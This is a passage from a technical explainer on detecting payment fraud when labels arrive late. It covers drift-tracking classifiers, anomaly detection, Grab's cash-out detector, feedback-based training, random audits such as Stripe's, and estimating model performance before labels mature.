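Dyer and colleagues' assumption that a class must overlap with its own previous position is stricter than necessary. In the example, the clusters were 10 units wide and moved 15 units at a time, so they never overlapped with their old positions, but SCARGC still labelled them correctly.

How far a class can drift before a classifier without new labels fails depends on its distance from the other classes. Sarnelle, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Limited and Gradual Concept Drift Assumption*, divide a class's distance from its own last position by its distance from the nearest other class's last position. In one test, COMPOSE classified 98.7% of cases correctly when this ratio was 0.33, 87% at 0.60 and 57% at 1.19. When two classes moved straight towards each other, COMPOSE failed once each had covered about half the distance between them.

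Two kinds of jump show what happens beyond that limit. With the centres at 50 and 90, half the distance is 20.

- Both clusters jump up by 25, to 75 and 115. Both are now nearest to the old fraud centre at 90, so SCARGC labels all payments as fraud. The genuine class is gone, and no later batch can bring it back.
- The clusters swap sides, with genuine payments moving to 80 and frauds to 60. SCARGC exchanges the two labels. The clusters are as clean as before, so the unlabelled data give no sign of the error.

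Tracking can also fail when clusters move slowly, if they run into each other. Suppose both approach 70 in small steps, merge, and separate again. The unlabelled payments are the same whether the clusters passed through each other or turned back. Clusters that circle around each other don't cause this problem. COMPOSE reached 99.99% accuracy on a stream of four rotating classes, although each class moves into places that another class used to occupy.

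When Sarnelle and colleagues reversed the movement right after the ratio had reached 1.19, COMPOSE's accuracy climbed back to 100%. It did not recover on real electricity prices, where accuracy was about 65% until an abrupt change around the twentieth of 55 batches, then 45% for the rest of the stream. Always predicting the more common class would have been right 58% of the time. Computing the ratio in advance would have shown that the data were unsuitable, but that requires labels for several batches.

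More recent work is meant to repair these failures. *AiGAS-dEVL-RC* (Arostegi, Bilbao and colleagues, 2025) deals with abrupt changes that recur, and *ARM-stream* (Cavalcanti, Cerri and Faria, 2025) deals with recovery after a clustering method has mislabelled cases.

### The number of clusters, and rare classes

Umer and Polikar compared seven versions of these methods on 15 streams, 14 of them synthetic, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Most scores were above 90%, but they depended on using the right number of clusters. The table shows SCARGC's results when that number was off by one.

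| Stream | One cluster too few | Best number | One too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes moving diagonally | not possible | 87.8% | 52.0% |
| Four classes rotating | 25.3% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Four classes rotating and expanding | 24.8% | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Typing rhythm (real data) | 57.4% | 88.1% | 58.1% |

A bank without labels cannot try several numbers and keep the best, so the middle column is the most it could hope for.

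This sensitivity may also explain a conflict between two papers. On the rotating and expanding classes, Umer and Polikar measured 92% accuracy for COMPOSE, while Fahy and Yang list an F1 score of 0.19, taken from earlier publications. F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, and here it is averaged over the classes. COMPOSE's accuracy on this stream fell to 25% with one cluster too few and 23% with one too many, so the low score could come from setting the wrong number of clusters. Fahy and Yang's own method beat COMPOSE and another tracker on six of ten streams, tied on two and lost on two. One of the wins was on the rotating and expanding classes, where it scored 0.33, though random guessing among four equally common classes scores 0.25. On the typing data, the only real stream in the test, it scored 0.76 and COMPOSE scored 0.85.

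For a bank, the bigger obstacle is that fraud is rare. Umer and Polikar tested the methods on telling rainy days from dry ones in 50 years of weather records. Only 31% of days were rainy and the two classes overlapped, and every method ended up classifying every day as dry, which gives 69% accuracy. At the example bank, classifying every transaction as legitimate would give 99% accuracy and catch no fraud. Dyer and colleagues had found COMPOSE competitive on the weather dataset with a method that receives labels in every batch, but that comparison means little if always answering "dry" scores nearly as well.

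The clustering step explains part of the problem. K-means favours compact clusters, so it often splits a large group in two instead of separating a small one. Suppose both classes are bell-shaped and equally wide on one feature, and 1% of payments are fraudulent. With two clusters, k-means separates the frauds only if they lie at least about nine standard deviations from the genuine payments. At any smaller distance it splits the genuine payments in half, and SCARGC would label one half as fraud.

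### Why unusual payments are not the same as frauds

Anomaly detection needs no labels, even at the start. It scores how unusual each payment is compared with the others. An isolation forest, for instance, cuts the data at random places and counts how many cuts it takes to isolate each payment. Unusual payments need few cuts.

By Bayes' rule, the fraud probability of a payment with features x is

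p(x) = P(y = 1) · P(x | y = 1) ÷ P(x).

An anomaly detector estimates only the last factor and ranks payments by 1/P(x). This gives the same order as p(x) only if P(x | y = 1) is the same everywhere, meaning that frauds are spread evenly over all possible kinds of payment. But fraudsters concentrate on what pays. Suppose the example bank's month looks like this:

| Kind of payment | Payments | Frauds | Share fraudulent |
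|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday purchases | 940,000 | 4,700 | 0.5% |
| Online gift cards | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% |
| Hotel bills abroad | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

If the bank can review 10,000 payments, a detector that ranks by rarity chooses the hotel bills and finds 300 frauds. Reviewing 10,000 random payments would find 100, and reviewing 10,000 gift card payments would find 1,000. The detector also gets worse as an attack grows. The first 50 payments of a new scheme may be very unusual, but 50,000 of them are a normal part of the traffic.

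The bank can combine anomaly detection with a supervised model in two ways. It can give the anomaly score to the model as an extra feature, and the model learns from past labels which unusual payments are risky. This improves the ranking of known fraud but brings back the dependence on late labels. The bank can also reserve some reviews for the anomaly detector. In the example, moving 1,000 reviews from gift cards to hotel bills misses 100 frauds and finds 30. The move is worthwhile only if those reviews also find, in an average month, more than 70 frauds of kinds not yet in the model's training labels.

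Missing labels make any detector look less precise than it is. They distort this comparison most for the anomaly detector, because its purpose is to find frauds that nobody has reported.

### Organised fraud and its cash-out points

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* describes a detector that Grab, a ride-hailing and payments company in Southeast Asia, uses against gangs with thousands of fake accounts. The detector is based on the argument that a gang can create accounts cheaply with scripts but must also get the money out through merchants, drivers or bank accounts. Each of these recipients has to pass an identity check or be recruited separately, so the cost per recipient does not fall as the gang grows. A large gang therefore keeps its costs down by sending the payments of many accounts to a few recipients.

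The detector uses weak signals, which are traits that are common among fake accounts but also occur among honest ones, such as a manipulated phone. For each recipient, it counts the transactions t and those with the signal, s. It then computes

p̃ = (s + M·p₀) ÷ (t + M) and z = (p̃ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀)/t),

where p₀ is the share of all transactions with the signal and M is the average number of transactions per recipient. Adding M imaginary average transactions keeps small recipients from standing out by chance. Take p₀ = 5% and M = 50. A merchant with two transactions, both from manipulated phones, gets z = 0.2. A merchant with 1,000 transactions, 70 of them from such phones, gets 2.8, and one with 900 out of 1,000 gets 117.

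Honest customers of the same shop also resemble each other, so Grab set its threshold from experience instead of using the usual z-score cutoff of 3. In quiet periods, the highest score among more than 1,000 recipients over more than 30 days was about 30, and the company chose 40.

In the first of two cases, from the second half of 2025, fake passengers used promotion codes to pay for trips with colluding drivers. More than 20,000 users had used a promotion on the day examined, and only 16% of them were known fraudsters. With the threshold at 10, the detector flagged 84 drivers and 3,650 passengers, and 91% of these passengers had accounts that Grab blocked after manual review. At a threshold of 40, precision was 93.7%, but the share of known fraudsters caught fell from 99.6% to 89.7%.

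These figures come from replaying past data. The attack subsided in late November because Grab paused some promotions, and the detector went live only on 19 December. It then flagged up to 300 remaining attackers a day, but other rules were also running, so the live period does not show how much the detector contributed.

In the second case, from the first half of 2025, gangs used stolen cards to top up fake accounts and spent the balance at colluding merchants. Manipulated phones have nothing to do with card payments, but the gangs' accounts shared them, and seven merchants exceeded the threshold on the day examined. The signal covered only 81 of about 145 known fraudsters, and the detector caught all 81.

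The paper reports a detection latency of one day and says the method can produce results on the day an attack occurs. In the card case, however, the flags surged 10 to 14 days after the top-ups, because there was no suspicious activity at the merchants until the gang spent the money. On the example bank's maturity curve, 26% to 34% of complaints would have arrived by then. In that case the detector is useful mainly because it flags accounts whose victims have not complained yet, and less because it is fast.

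Counting signals may work as well as the z-score when an attack is concentrated. In both cases, ranking recipients by the number of signals picked the same ones as the z-score did at a threshold of 40. The z-score did better on a public graph of product reviews into which the researchers inserted artificial fraud. There, 92% of the users it flagged were fraudulent, compared with 78% for FRAUDAR, an established method that looks for dense groups of connections, and 57% for counting. FRAUDAR did not have access to the weak signal, so the comparison favours the new method. When the inserted connections were sparse, all the methods failed. The researchers did not test the new method against a supervised model, because training one would have required the missing labels.

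A gang can evade the detector with enough effort. With the figures above, the merchant with 900 suspicious payments would need about 4,250 extra payments without the signal to get below 40. Splitting the payments is easier. Seven merchants with about 130 suspicious payments each would all stay below the threshold, so a small gang can escape. But a gang with 90,000 such payments would need roughly 600 merchants, each with its own identity check.

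### Checking precision when a tenth of the labels exist

For the card case, the only labels were a police list that stopped growing partway through. On the day examined, the detector flagged 466 users, of whom 81 were on the list, a precision of 17%. This is a lower limit because it treats the other 385 as innocent.

The researchers drew 20 of the 385 at random and looked up what had become of them about 15 months later. Grab had deactivated all 20 accounts. If only 85% of the 385 were fraudsters, a sample of 20 would contain no innocent user about one time in 25. Taking 85% as a cautious estimate gives a precision of

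(81 + 0.85 × 385) ÷ 466 = 88%,

and the paper states it as at least 87%. A bank can use the same method with any detector. It needs a random sample of the flagged cases without labels, and someone to establish the truth for each. A clean sample of 100 would raise the 85% to about 96%.

The check is the weak point because a ban does not prove that the account was already fraudulent on the day the detector flagged it, and Grab banned many of the accounts in later fraud cases. The paper also omits the share of unflagged accounts with similar activity that had been deactivated after 15 months. If that share were also high, the 20 bans would prove little.

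A second piece of evidence, which requires no labels, is that the flags stopped when the fraudulent top-ups stopped. If 83% of the flags had been false alarms caused by ordinary customers, those false alarms should have continued, unless the merchants' ordinary customers changed at the same time.

None of this measures the fraud that the detector missed. To measure it, the bank would have to sample unflagged users, and it would need a much larger sample because fraud is rare among them.

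### Where no usable label arrives

Promotion abuse produces no complaints, because the platform itself pays. Instant bank transfers produce few. At the rate in the Brazilian figures on which the simulator PixSim is based, a bank with 1,000,000 transfers a month would have about 56 accepted claims to learn from, and victims who were tricked into sending the money themselves may never file one.

| Method | Assumption in place of labels | Fit with instant transfers |
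|---|---|---|
| Tracking clusters | Each class stays nearer to its own last position than to any other class's | Poor, because frauds are rare and new scams start suddenly |
| Anomaly detection | Frauds are spread evenly, so the rarest payments are the riskiest | Partial: it can notice an emptied account but not a transfer of an ordinary amount |
| Structural detection | Gangs reuse a few recipients, and their payments share a trait | Good, if recipient accounts are hard to obtain |

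How far a bank can rely on structure depends on the last condition. Criminals often receive transfers in the accounts of money mules, people who lend or sell their bank access. The pattern is visible when mules are expensive, because a gang must then send many transfers to each account, but a gang with cheap mules can drop each account after a few uses. The researchers at Grab expect their method to weaken in the same way where criminals can cash out through loosely controlled cryptocurrency exchanges.

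## Getting some true labels early

By phoning the customer, a card issuer can often find out within a day whether a payment was fraudulent. It can't phone everyone, so it has to decide whom to call and what it can learn from the answers of a small, selected group.

### The alert-feedback loop

Bank investigators usually call about the payments that the model scores as riskiest. Their findings, known as feedback, go into the next round of training, so the current model's scores determine which recent payments the next model is trained on. Labels for all other payments arrive late.

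*Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) tested how a model should learn from both investigators' labels and labels that arrive later. It used 21.8 million payments by European cardholders from 2013–14 and 7.6 million from 2014, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Each day a model ranked about 160,000 payments, investigators checked the top 100, and the labels of the other payments arrived after seven days.

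The researchers argued that feedback and late labels pose different learning problems. Feedback is recent, while late labels may describe fraud patterns that have since changed. More than half of the feedback can be fraud, compared with 0.2% of all payments. The model also selects the feedback cases, so they include almost no ordinary purchases. The researchers therefore trained one model on the last 700 feedback cases and another on 16 days of late labels, and averaged their two scores. For comparison, they trained a single model on both kinds of data together.

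| Training data | Frauds among 100 daily alerts, 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Late labels only | 54.0 | 54.9 |
| Both, pooled in one model | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Both, two models averaged | 69.7 | 65.7 |

On the 2013 data, averaging two models led to about 13 more confirmed frauds a day than pooling, with the same number of calls. The result was similar when a set of 16 models, one for each day, replaced the model for late labels.

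Pooling fails partly because the 700 feedback cases are mixed with 2.6 million others. The sampling makes this worse, because each decision tree in the pooled model trained on all the frauds and an equally large random sample of genuine payments. With the 2013 figures, that is about 5,300 of each, so a tree's sample would include on average less than one of the roughly 300 false alarms in the feedback. The separate feedback model trained on all of these false alarms, which are the genuine payments that look most like fraud.

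The feedback also helped after sudden changes. The researchers joined months from 2013 to months from 2014 to create three abrupt drifts. In the month after each drift, the averaged models had a precision of 71%, 59% and 68%, compared with 57%, 39% and 55% for the pooled model.

The seven-day delay is optimistic because the experiment gave the model the final label of every payment after a week, while on the example bank's curve only 19% of complaints arrive by then. In practice, late labels would be older or less complete, which would probably make feedback more valuable.

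### What later work confirmed and changed

In their longer paper, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues repeated the comparison on more than 75 million online payments from three years, with 100 cards checked each day. Averaging two models again gave more precise alerts than pooling. In ten streams with artificial drift, the share of fraudulent cards among those checked fell by 7.7% for the averaged models and by 12.5% for the model that used only late labels. Weighting the two models equally worked well, and choosing the best weight for each day in hindsight brought almost no gain.

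In the longer paper, the model trained only on feedback had many frauds among its top 100 alerts but was by far the worst at ranking all payments. A bank that uses scores to approve or refuse every payment therefore shouldn't rely on such a model alone.

Weighting each case by the inverse of its selection probability, the usual correction for a selected sample, lowered precision. Investigators are most likely to check the riskiest payments, so the weights reduce the influence of the frauds most useful for training. The weighting worked when the researchers drew training cases at random from payments above €500, so that selection depended only on the amount.

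Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested whether some checks should go to payments other than the riskiest. They used 12 million transactions over 60 days from the payment company Worldline, again with 100 checks a day, and set aside five for these other payments. Choosing the five at random made detection significantly worse than checking only the riskiest payments. Choosing payments with fraud scores near 50% didn't improve detection.

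But the experiment was too small to show what exploration can achieve. Five random checks a day for 60 days make 300 checks, which would find 0.6 frauds on average at a fraud rate of 0.2%. Checking payments with scores near 0.5 was hardly more promising, since only 0.35% of those scored between 0.49 and 0.51 were fraudulent. The model's scores were far too high because it had trained on equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments.

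A change that needed no extra checks did help. Carcillo and colleagues added 1,000 random unchecked payments a day to the training data and labelled them all genuine. About two of the 1,000 labels would be wrong, but the training data now included ordinary purchases, and the precision of the model's alerts rose by 5.84%. Precision was highest with about 4,000 such payments a day. The gain was 3.21% when they ranked cards instead of payments and used a model also trained on late labels. It may have been smaller because the late labels already covered ordinary purchases.

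### Random audits

A bank that gets feedback only on the riskiest payments can't tell how much fraud it approves or how many honest customers it refuses. It can estimate both by picking some cases at random, finding their true labels and applying inverse-propensity weights, which are exact because the bank sets the probabilities itself. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels and Distribution Shifts*, note that a random audit gives a representative sample and that, without one, a lender cannot check any correction for the applicants it rejects.

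Suppose the example bank approves a million payments each month and would normally refuse another 10,000, of which 60% are fraudulent. It lets a random share of those 10,000 through and counts the frauds, which cost $100 each.

| Share let through | Payments | Frauds | Loss | Standard error of the estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 60 | $6,000 | 4.9 points |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | $30,000 | 2.2 points |
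| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | $120,000 | 1.1 points |

Halving the standard error costs four times as much. Letting payments through also doesn't make their labels arrive sooner, so the first precision estimates would be too low. With a 5% share, the bank can avoid this by phoning all 500 customers, about 17 a day. An issuing bank can even keep refusing the payments and ask the customers whether they tried to make them. This causes no fraud losses but misses people who don't answer.

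To measure the fraud it approves, the bank could phone customers about 1,000 random approved payments. If 1% of approved payments are fraudulent, it would find about ten frauds and could estimate the rate with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. The same 1,000 calls about alerts with 60% precision would find about 600 frauds, so the audit would mean finding about 590 fewer.

Auditing high-scoring payments at a higher rate finds more frauds with the same number of calls. Suppose half of the approved frauds are among the 50,000 highest-scoring payments. The bank makes 500 calls in that group and 500 among the other 950,000 payments, so each call represents 100 payments in the first group and 1,900 in the second. The standard error is still 0.31 percentage points, but the bank finds about 53 frauds instead of the ten it would find by auditing all payments at the same rate.

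### Random audits at Stripe

The online payment company Stripe has used audits of this kind. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat published in 2018, describes the problem that led to them. Stripe trained a fraud model and blocked the payments it scored above a threshold. A year later, the company trained a new model in the same way on newer data. The new model was much worse in validation and in use, mainly because the old one had blocked much of the fraud that the new one should have learned from.

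Manapat's first remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would block and give each a weight of 20 in training and testing. In his invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above the threshold. Stripe lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which count as 80,000 frauds after weighting. Another 10,000 frauds score below the threshold, so the model catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

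Letting through a flat 5% of payments above the threshold wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe therefore lets through more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least sure, and very few with the highest scores. In one of Manapat's illustrations, the probability of letting a payment through is 30% at a score of 55, 20% at 65, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at 100. Stripe can use the weighted records to estimate the precision of any number of new models or thresholds, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions that are running.

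Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable, however. A payment let through with a probability of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, so Stripe's precision estimate, calculated over the last 90 days, jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. The method also assumes that cases are independent, but a thief whose payment fails will try again. Manapat therefore recommends allowing or blocking all attempts in a checkout session together.

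Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had ruled out such exploration for investigators because they thought investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine. Stripe's method avoids this objection because its labels come from chargebacks, though they still arrive late.

### Choosing which cases to label

In active learning, the system requests labels for the cases whose labels should improve the model most, often those it is least sure about. Most methods assume that each label arrives immediately. Delay makes the choice of cases worse in two ways.

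First, the system may keep requesting information it has already requested. Suppose a new kind of fraud appears and the model's predictions on it are uncertain. If answers come immediately, a few dozen calls may be enough to reduce that uncertainty, and the system moves on to other cases. With a week's delay, the predictions stay just as uncertain all week, and all 700 calls may go to the same attack.

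Second, the label may arrive too late to be used for long. If the bank trains on payments from the last 30 days and a label takes 25 days to arrive, the bank can use it for only five days.

Pham, Kottke and colleagues (2021), in *Stream-based active learning for sliding windows under the influence of verification latency*, estimate how useful a label will be when it arrives. Their method removes training cases that will be too old by then and adds simulated values for labels that are still pending. It assumes that the arrival date is known in advance.

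*Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer, 2022) allows for a delay between requesting a label and receiving it. The method guesses each missing label by a vote among the three most similar labelled cases. Recent cases get so much more weight that the most recent of the three nearly always determines the guess. The method then treats these guesses as real labels when choosing which case to ask about next.

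The experiments used nine data streams of about 1,500 to 18,000 cases, with average delays of up to 300 cases and a training window of 500. When the method of Pham and colleagues was set for the wrong delay, its accuracy fell by 0.87% on average. The new method did significantly better than Pham's across all streams, delays and labelling budgets, even though Pham's was given the true average delay.

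Castellani and colleagues' system also changed its labelling rate after detecting a drift. It requested labels at four times the normal rate for 143 cases and at half the normal rate for the next 857, which kept the total number of labels the same. With this schedule, labelling 5% of cases gave accuracy comparable to labelling all of them.

These results may not carry over to card fraud. In seven of the streams, the researchers created the drift by corrupting the most informative features, so a detector that uses only the features could detect it, which it couldn't do with pure concept drift. They chose that detector because one that used labels worked well only when more than 25% of cases were labelled and delays were under 200 cases. Asking about 5% of payments would also mean 50,000 calls a month at the example bank.

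### When audits justify automation

A bank can also use random audits to decide which payments need no human review. Deng's rule, published in August 2026, lets the bank approve low-scoring payments automatically only if the audited fraud rate plus the drift allowance is below a limit. A similar test covers automatic blocking. All other payments go to staff, who also carry out the audits.

One of Deng's examples uses IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments. On the first day of the test, 6,643 audits of low-scoring payments had results, and 85 of them (1.28%) had found fraud. The upper estimate, which allowed for chance and for the many thresholds tested, was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit. The rule approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments automatically. Staff reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, so they handled 24% of all payments. Of the approved payments,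 1.48% were fraudulent.

That example assumes no drift. The audits were 15.2 days old on average and the margin under the limit was 0.094 points, so assuming a drift of more than about 0.006 points a day would have ruled out that threshold.

For each of three datasets, Deng trained a model once on the early part and applied the rule to the later part. In the table, labels are assumed to arrive after three periods, and the drift allowance per period is given as a share of the limit.

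| Dataset and period | Limit on approved fraud | Automated, no drift allowance | Handled by staff, no drift allowance | Automated, allowance of 1% | Automated, allowance of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, days | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 53.0% | 5.4% |
| ULB card payments, hours | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 5.4% |
| Elliptic++ Bitcoin transactions, time steps | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 73.8% | 59.5% |

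The automated and staff shares add up to more than 100% because staff audit some automated cases. Automatic blocking passed the test only on the Bitcoin data. For the card and online payments, the evidence supported only automatic approval.

More audits don't always save work. On IEEE-CIS, staff handled 27.0% of payments at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10%, 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. With too few audits the rule can approve fewer payments, and with too many the audits take up staff time. Late labels also reduce automation. On the Bitcoin data with a 20% audit rate, the automated share fell from 75.3% with immediate labels to 42.4% with a delay of seven time steps.

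A simpler rule that also used recent audits, but made no allowance for drift, needed 0.9 to 7.2 points less staff work across all three datasets. The comparison sets the drift allowance to zero, so the extra work must come from other differences between the two rules, such as a stricter statistical test. Deng instead attributes it to taking the age of the evidence into account.

Deng simulated the random audits and the label delays, and no investigators took part, so the study doesn't show how the rule would work in a bank. One test planned in advance also failed. Deng expected a drift allowance of 10% of the limit per period to stop all automation on a fourth dataset, of synthetic account applications, but 99.2% of cases remained automated.

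The drift allowance is the hardest input to justify. In a simulation where the true fraud rate was just above the limit, the rule wrongly permitted automation in up to 4% of trials when the allowance was correct, and in up to 61% when it was half the true value. Setting it 50% too high made such errors very rare, but the rule then permitted safe automation in only 1.2% of trials, down from 29.5%. Deng tried to estimate a suitable allowance from the audits in the earlier data, but there were so few that the upper bounds on the change in the fraud rate from one period to the next were typically 8 to 16 times the limit.

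## Measuring and monitoring a model before its labels arrive

Random audits give a bank a few true labels early, but the bank also needs to know how well its model handles the other million payments. The usual tests for classifiers assume that the labels are available, so late labels distort their results.

### What the usual tests get wrong

Researchers who work on data streams normally use test-then-train evaluation, in which the model scores each case, has its score checked against the label, and learns from the case before scoring the next one. This method assumes that labels arrive immediately, which Prati and de Faria list among the assumptions that fail in real streams. At the example bank, a payment arrives about every three seconds, so every complaint would have to come in within about three seconds. A model tested this way learns from frauds that nobody has reported yet. Continuous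 re-evaluation, which scores waiting cases again until their labels arrive, allows for the delay but suits only decisions that someone can still change.

The simplest alternative is to score only payments with known labels. If the bank waits 90 days and then averages over a month of payments, the result describes the model's performance about 105 days ago. If it doesn't wait, the result depends on which labels arrive first. Suppose the model flags 6,000 of a month's 10,000 frauds, so its recall (the share of frauds it catches) is 60%. Investigators phone about every flagged payment within a day, but the bank learns about the other 4,000 frauds only from complaints.

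| Age of the payments | Flagged frauds known | Missed frauds known | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6,000 | 758 | 89% |
| 30 days | 6,000 | 2,374 | 72% |
| 90 days | 6,000 | 3,731 | 62% |

On a chart of recall by month, the newest month always looks best, which can hide a real decline. If recall fell to 50% in the newest month, the chart would still show 84% for that month after 7 days, compared with 62% for the month that is 90 days old. To see the decline, the bank has to compare months at the same age, so it should compare the 84% with the 89% that the older month showed after 7 days.

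Labelling frauds and genuine payments at different speeds doesn't distort recall, because recall is calculated only from frauds. In a single simulated run where positive cases got their labels after 60 steps and negative ones after 5, Prati and de Faria measured a recall of 0.86 on the known labels and 0.71 on all labels. They attribute the gap to one class getting its labels before the other. But over 200 runs of a similar simulation, the average error in recall was −0.003, so the gap in the single run was probably due to chance.

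### A backtest with the labels of the time

The replay that compared waiting times was a backtest, which trains on the labels known at the time and grades with mature ones. Suppose that in December 2026 the bank wants to know what would have happened if it had retrained on 1 June without any wait. Its table of payments now has labels for all 10,000 frauds from the 30 days before 1 June, but only about 3,400 of them had a label on that date. A backtest that trains on the finished table uses about three times as many labelled frauds as the bank had, without any fake negatives, so it makes early training look better than it was.

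To avoid this, the bank needs a log that records every new or revised label and the date it arrived. The label known on a given date is the latest entry up to that date.

| Payment | Log entries | Label known on 1 June | Label known on 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 3 May | Fraud, 20 May | Fraud | Fraud |
| B, 10 May | Fraud, 15 June | None | Fraud |
| C, 12 May | Fraud, 18 May; withdrawn, 9 July | Fraud | Genuine |
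| D, 14 May | None | None | Genuine |

The backtest then runs as follows:

1. Choose a training date, here 1 June, and rebuild the label table from the entries up to that date.
2. Rebuild the features in the same way. A feature such as "frauds at this shop in the last 30 days" may count only frauds that the bank knew about when the payment took place.
3. Train the model as the bank would have done, with its usual waiting time and correction. The maturity curve and the threshold must also come from the entries up to 1 June.
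4. Add the release lag. If it is 28 days, the model goes live on 29 June and scores the payments of the next 30 days.
5. Grade these scores with the labels known on 1 December, when even the youngest of the payments is 126 days old.
6. Move the training date forward by a month and repeat.

If the bank graded with the labels of 28 July instead, many flagged frauds would still count as false alarms.

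If the database overwrote old labels when new ones arrived, the bank may be able to recover the arrival dates from its chargeback files. Otherwise it can draw them at random from the maturity curve, much as Prati and de Faria simulated the delays in their fraud experiments. Drawing every date from one curve loses any link between the delay and the kind of payment, such as a difference in delay between customers with phone alerts and those with monthly statements. Using a separate curve for each group can preserve that link. No version of the backtest covers payments the old model refused, except those the bank let through at random.

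### Estimating performance from the scores

A backtest describes a past period. For this week's payments, the bank has only the scores, but it may be able to estimate the classifier's performance from them if they are calibrated, meaning that 20% of the payments with a score of 20% are fraudulent. A flagged payment with score p then counts as p caught frauds and 1 − p false alarms, and an unflagged one counts as p missed frauds and 1 − p correct passes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* names confidence-based performance estimation, by the software company NannyML, as the main open-source method of this kind.

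Here are five payments, with the bank's threshold of 20%:

| Score | Flagged | Caught frauds | False alarms | Missed frauds | Correct passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.10 | | |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.40 | | |
| 0.30 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.70 | | |
| 0.15 | No | | | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | No | | | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Total | | 1.80 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.80 |

The expected accuracy is (1.80 + 1.80) ÷ 5, or 72%. The expected precision is 1.80 ÷ 3, or 60%, and the recall is 1.80 ÷ 2.00, or 90%. The recall is approximate because the number of frauds is uncertain. There is a 2% chance that none of the five payments is fraudulent, which would make recall undefined (0 ÷ 0). This problem disappears with many payments, but it can matter for small groups. A group with 20 payments a day and 1% fraud needs a 23-day window to have a 99% chance of containing at least one fraud. If every label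 took exactly 30 days to arrive, the window would need to be 53 days to have the same chance of containing a labelled fraud.

Suppose that fraudsters change their methods while the payments keep the same features, and the true probabilities of fraud become 0.45, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.55. The scores haven't changed, so the estimates are still 72% for accuracy, 60% for precision and 90% for recall. The true figures are now 47%, 35% and 60%. With a million payments, the estimates would have almost no chance variation but would still be wrong.

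*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that the method typically overestimates performance after concept drift. But if all kinds of fraud become more common, the scores are too low, and so is the estimated precision.

Two other problems can arise without concept drift. Fake negatives lower the scores of a model trained on recent payments, so the estimated precision is also too low. Scores that are right on average can also be wrong for each kind of payment. Suppose a score of 10% covers equal numbers of domestic payments with 5% fraud and foreign payments with 15%. If three quarters of these payments are foreign in August, the true share of frauds rises from 10% to 12.5%. The bank can check calibration only with mature labels, so it learns how well calibrated the scores were some months ago.

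### Counting open cases with probabilities

Prati and de Faria combine the labels that have arrived with estimates for the rest. When a case arrives, the method converts the model's score into a probability, using a calibration curve fitted to the labels known so far, and adds fractions of the case to the counts as in the table above. It stores these fractions, and when the label arrives, it subtracts them and adds the true result. Older cases gradually lose weight, and once a case weighs almost nothing, the method stops waiting for its label.

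The estimates are unbiased if the probabilities are calibrated and the arrival of a label doesn't depend on the true class. Card complaints violate the second condition. For example, if 1,000 flagged payments each have a 20% risk of fraud, the expected total is 200 frauds. After 30 days, complaints have confirmed 119 of them. If the other 881 payments still count as 0.2 frauds each, they add 176, and the estimate is 295 instead of 200. The delayed feedback model's correction counts each unconfirmed payment as only 0.092 frauds, which brings the estimate back to 200.

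In the main tests, the model's decision affected whether a label became known. Outcomes were known for every approved case but for only a random 10% of flagged cases. If a model flags 600 of 1,000 frauds, the known labels then include 60 caught frauds and 400 missed ones, so recall appears to be 13% instead of 60%. Across 200 simulated runs, recall calculated from the known labels was 0.43 too low on average. When unlabeled cases were also counted, each weighted by its probability of fraud, recall was 0.01 too high on average.

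Results on two real data streams were more mixed. One contained 284,807 card payments, and the other records of normal and hostile network traffic. The table shows the average error of each estimate over 15 runs.

| Data and average delay | Labels used | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments, no delay | Known only | −0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | With estimates | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
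| Card payments, 300 payments | Known only | −0.42 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| | With estimates | −0.14 | −0.005 | −0.010 |
| Network traffic, 300 records | Known only | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| | With estimates | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.05 |

The estimates of recall were close to the true values on the network data and, without delay, on the card data. The absolute errors in precision and F1 on the card data were small, but so were the true values, at about 0.007 and 0.014. With delay, the method underestimated F1 there by about two thirds. The delay of 300 payments was also short, about three minutes of the two days that the card data cover.

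Precision on the known labels was nearly exact from the start because it depends only on flagged cases, and a random 10% of those is a fair sample. The method supplemented this sample with the model's probabilities, which were too low. In one run on the network data, they averaged 0.86 for the flagged cases without labels, 96% of which were attacks. Inverse-propensity weighting with the exact audit probabilities was nearly unbiased for all the measures in both streams. A bank that sets its own audit probabilities can therefore use the weights without calibrated scores, although the estimates become noisy when audits find few frauds.

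### A second model that predicts errors

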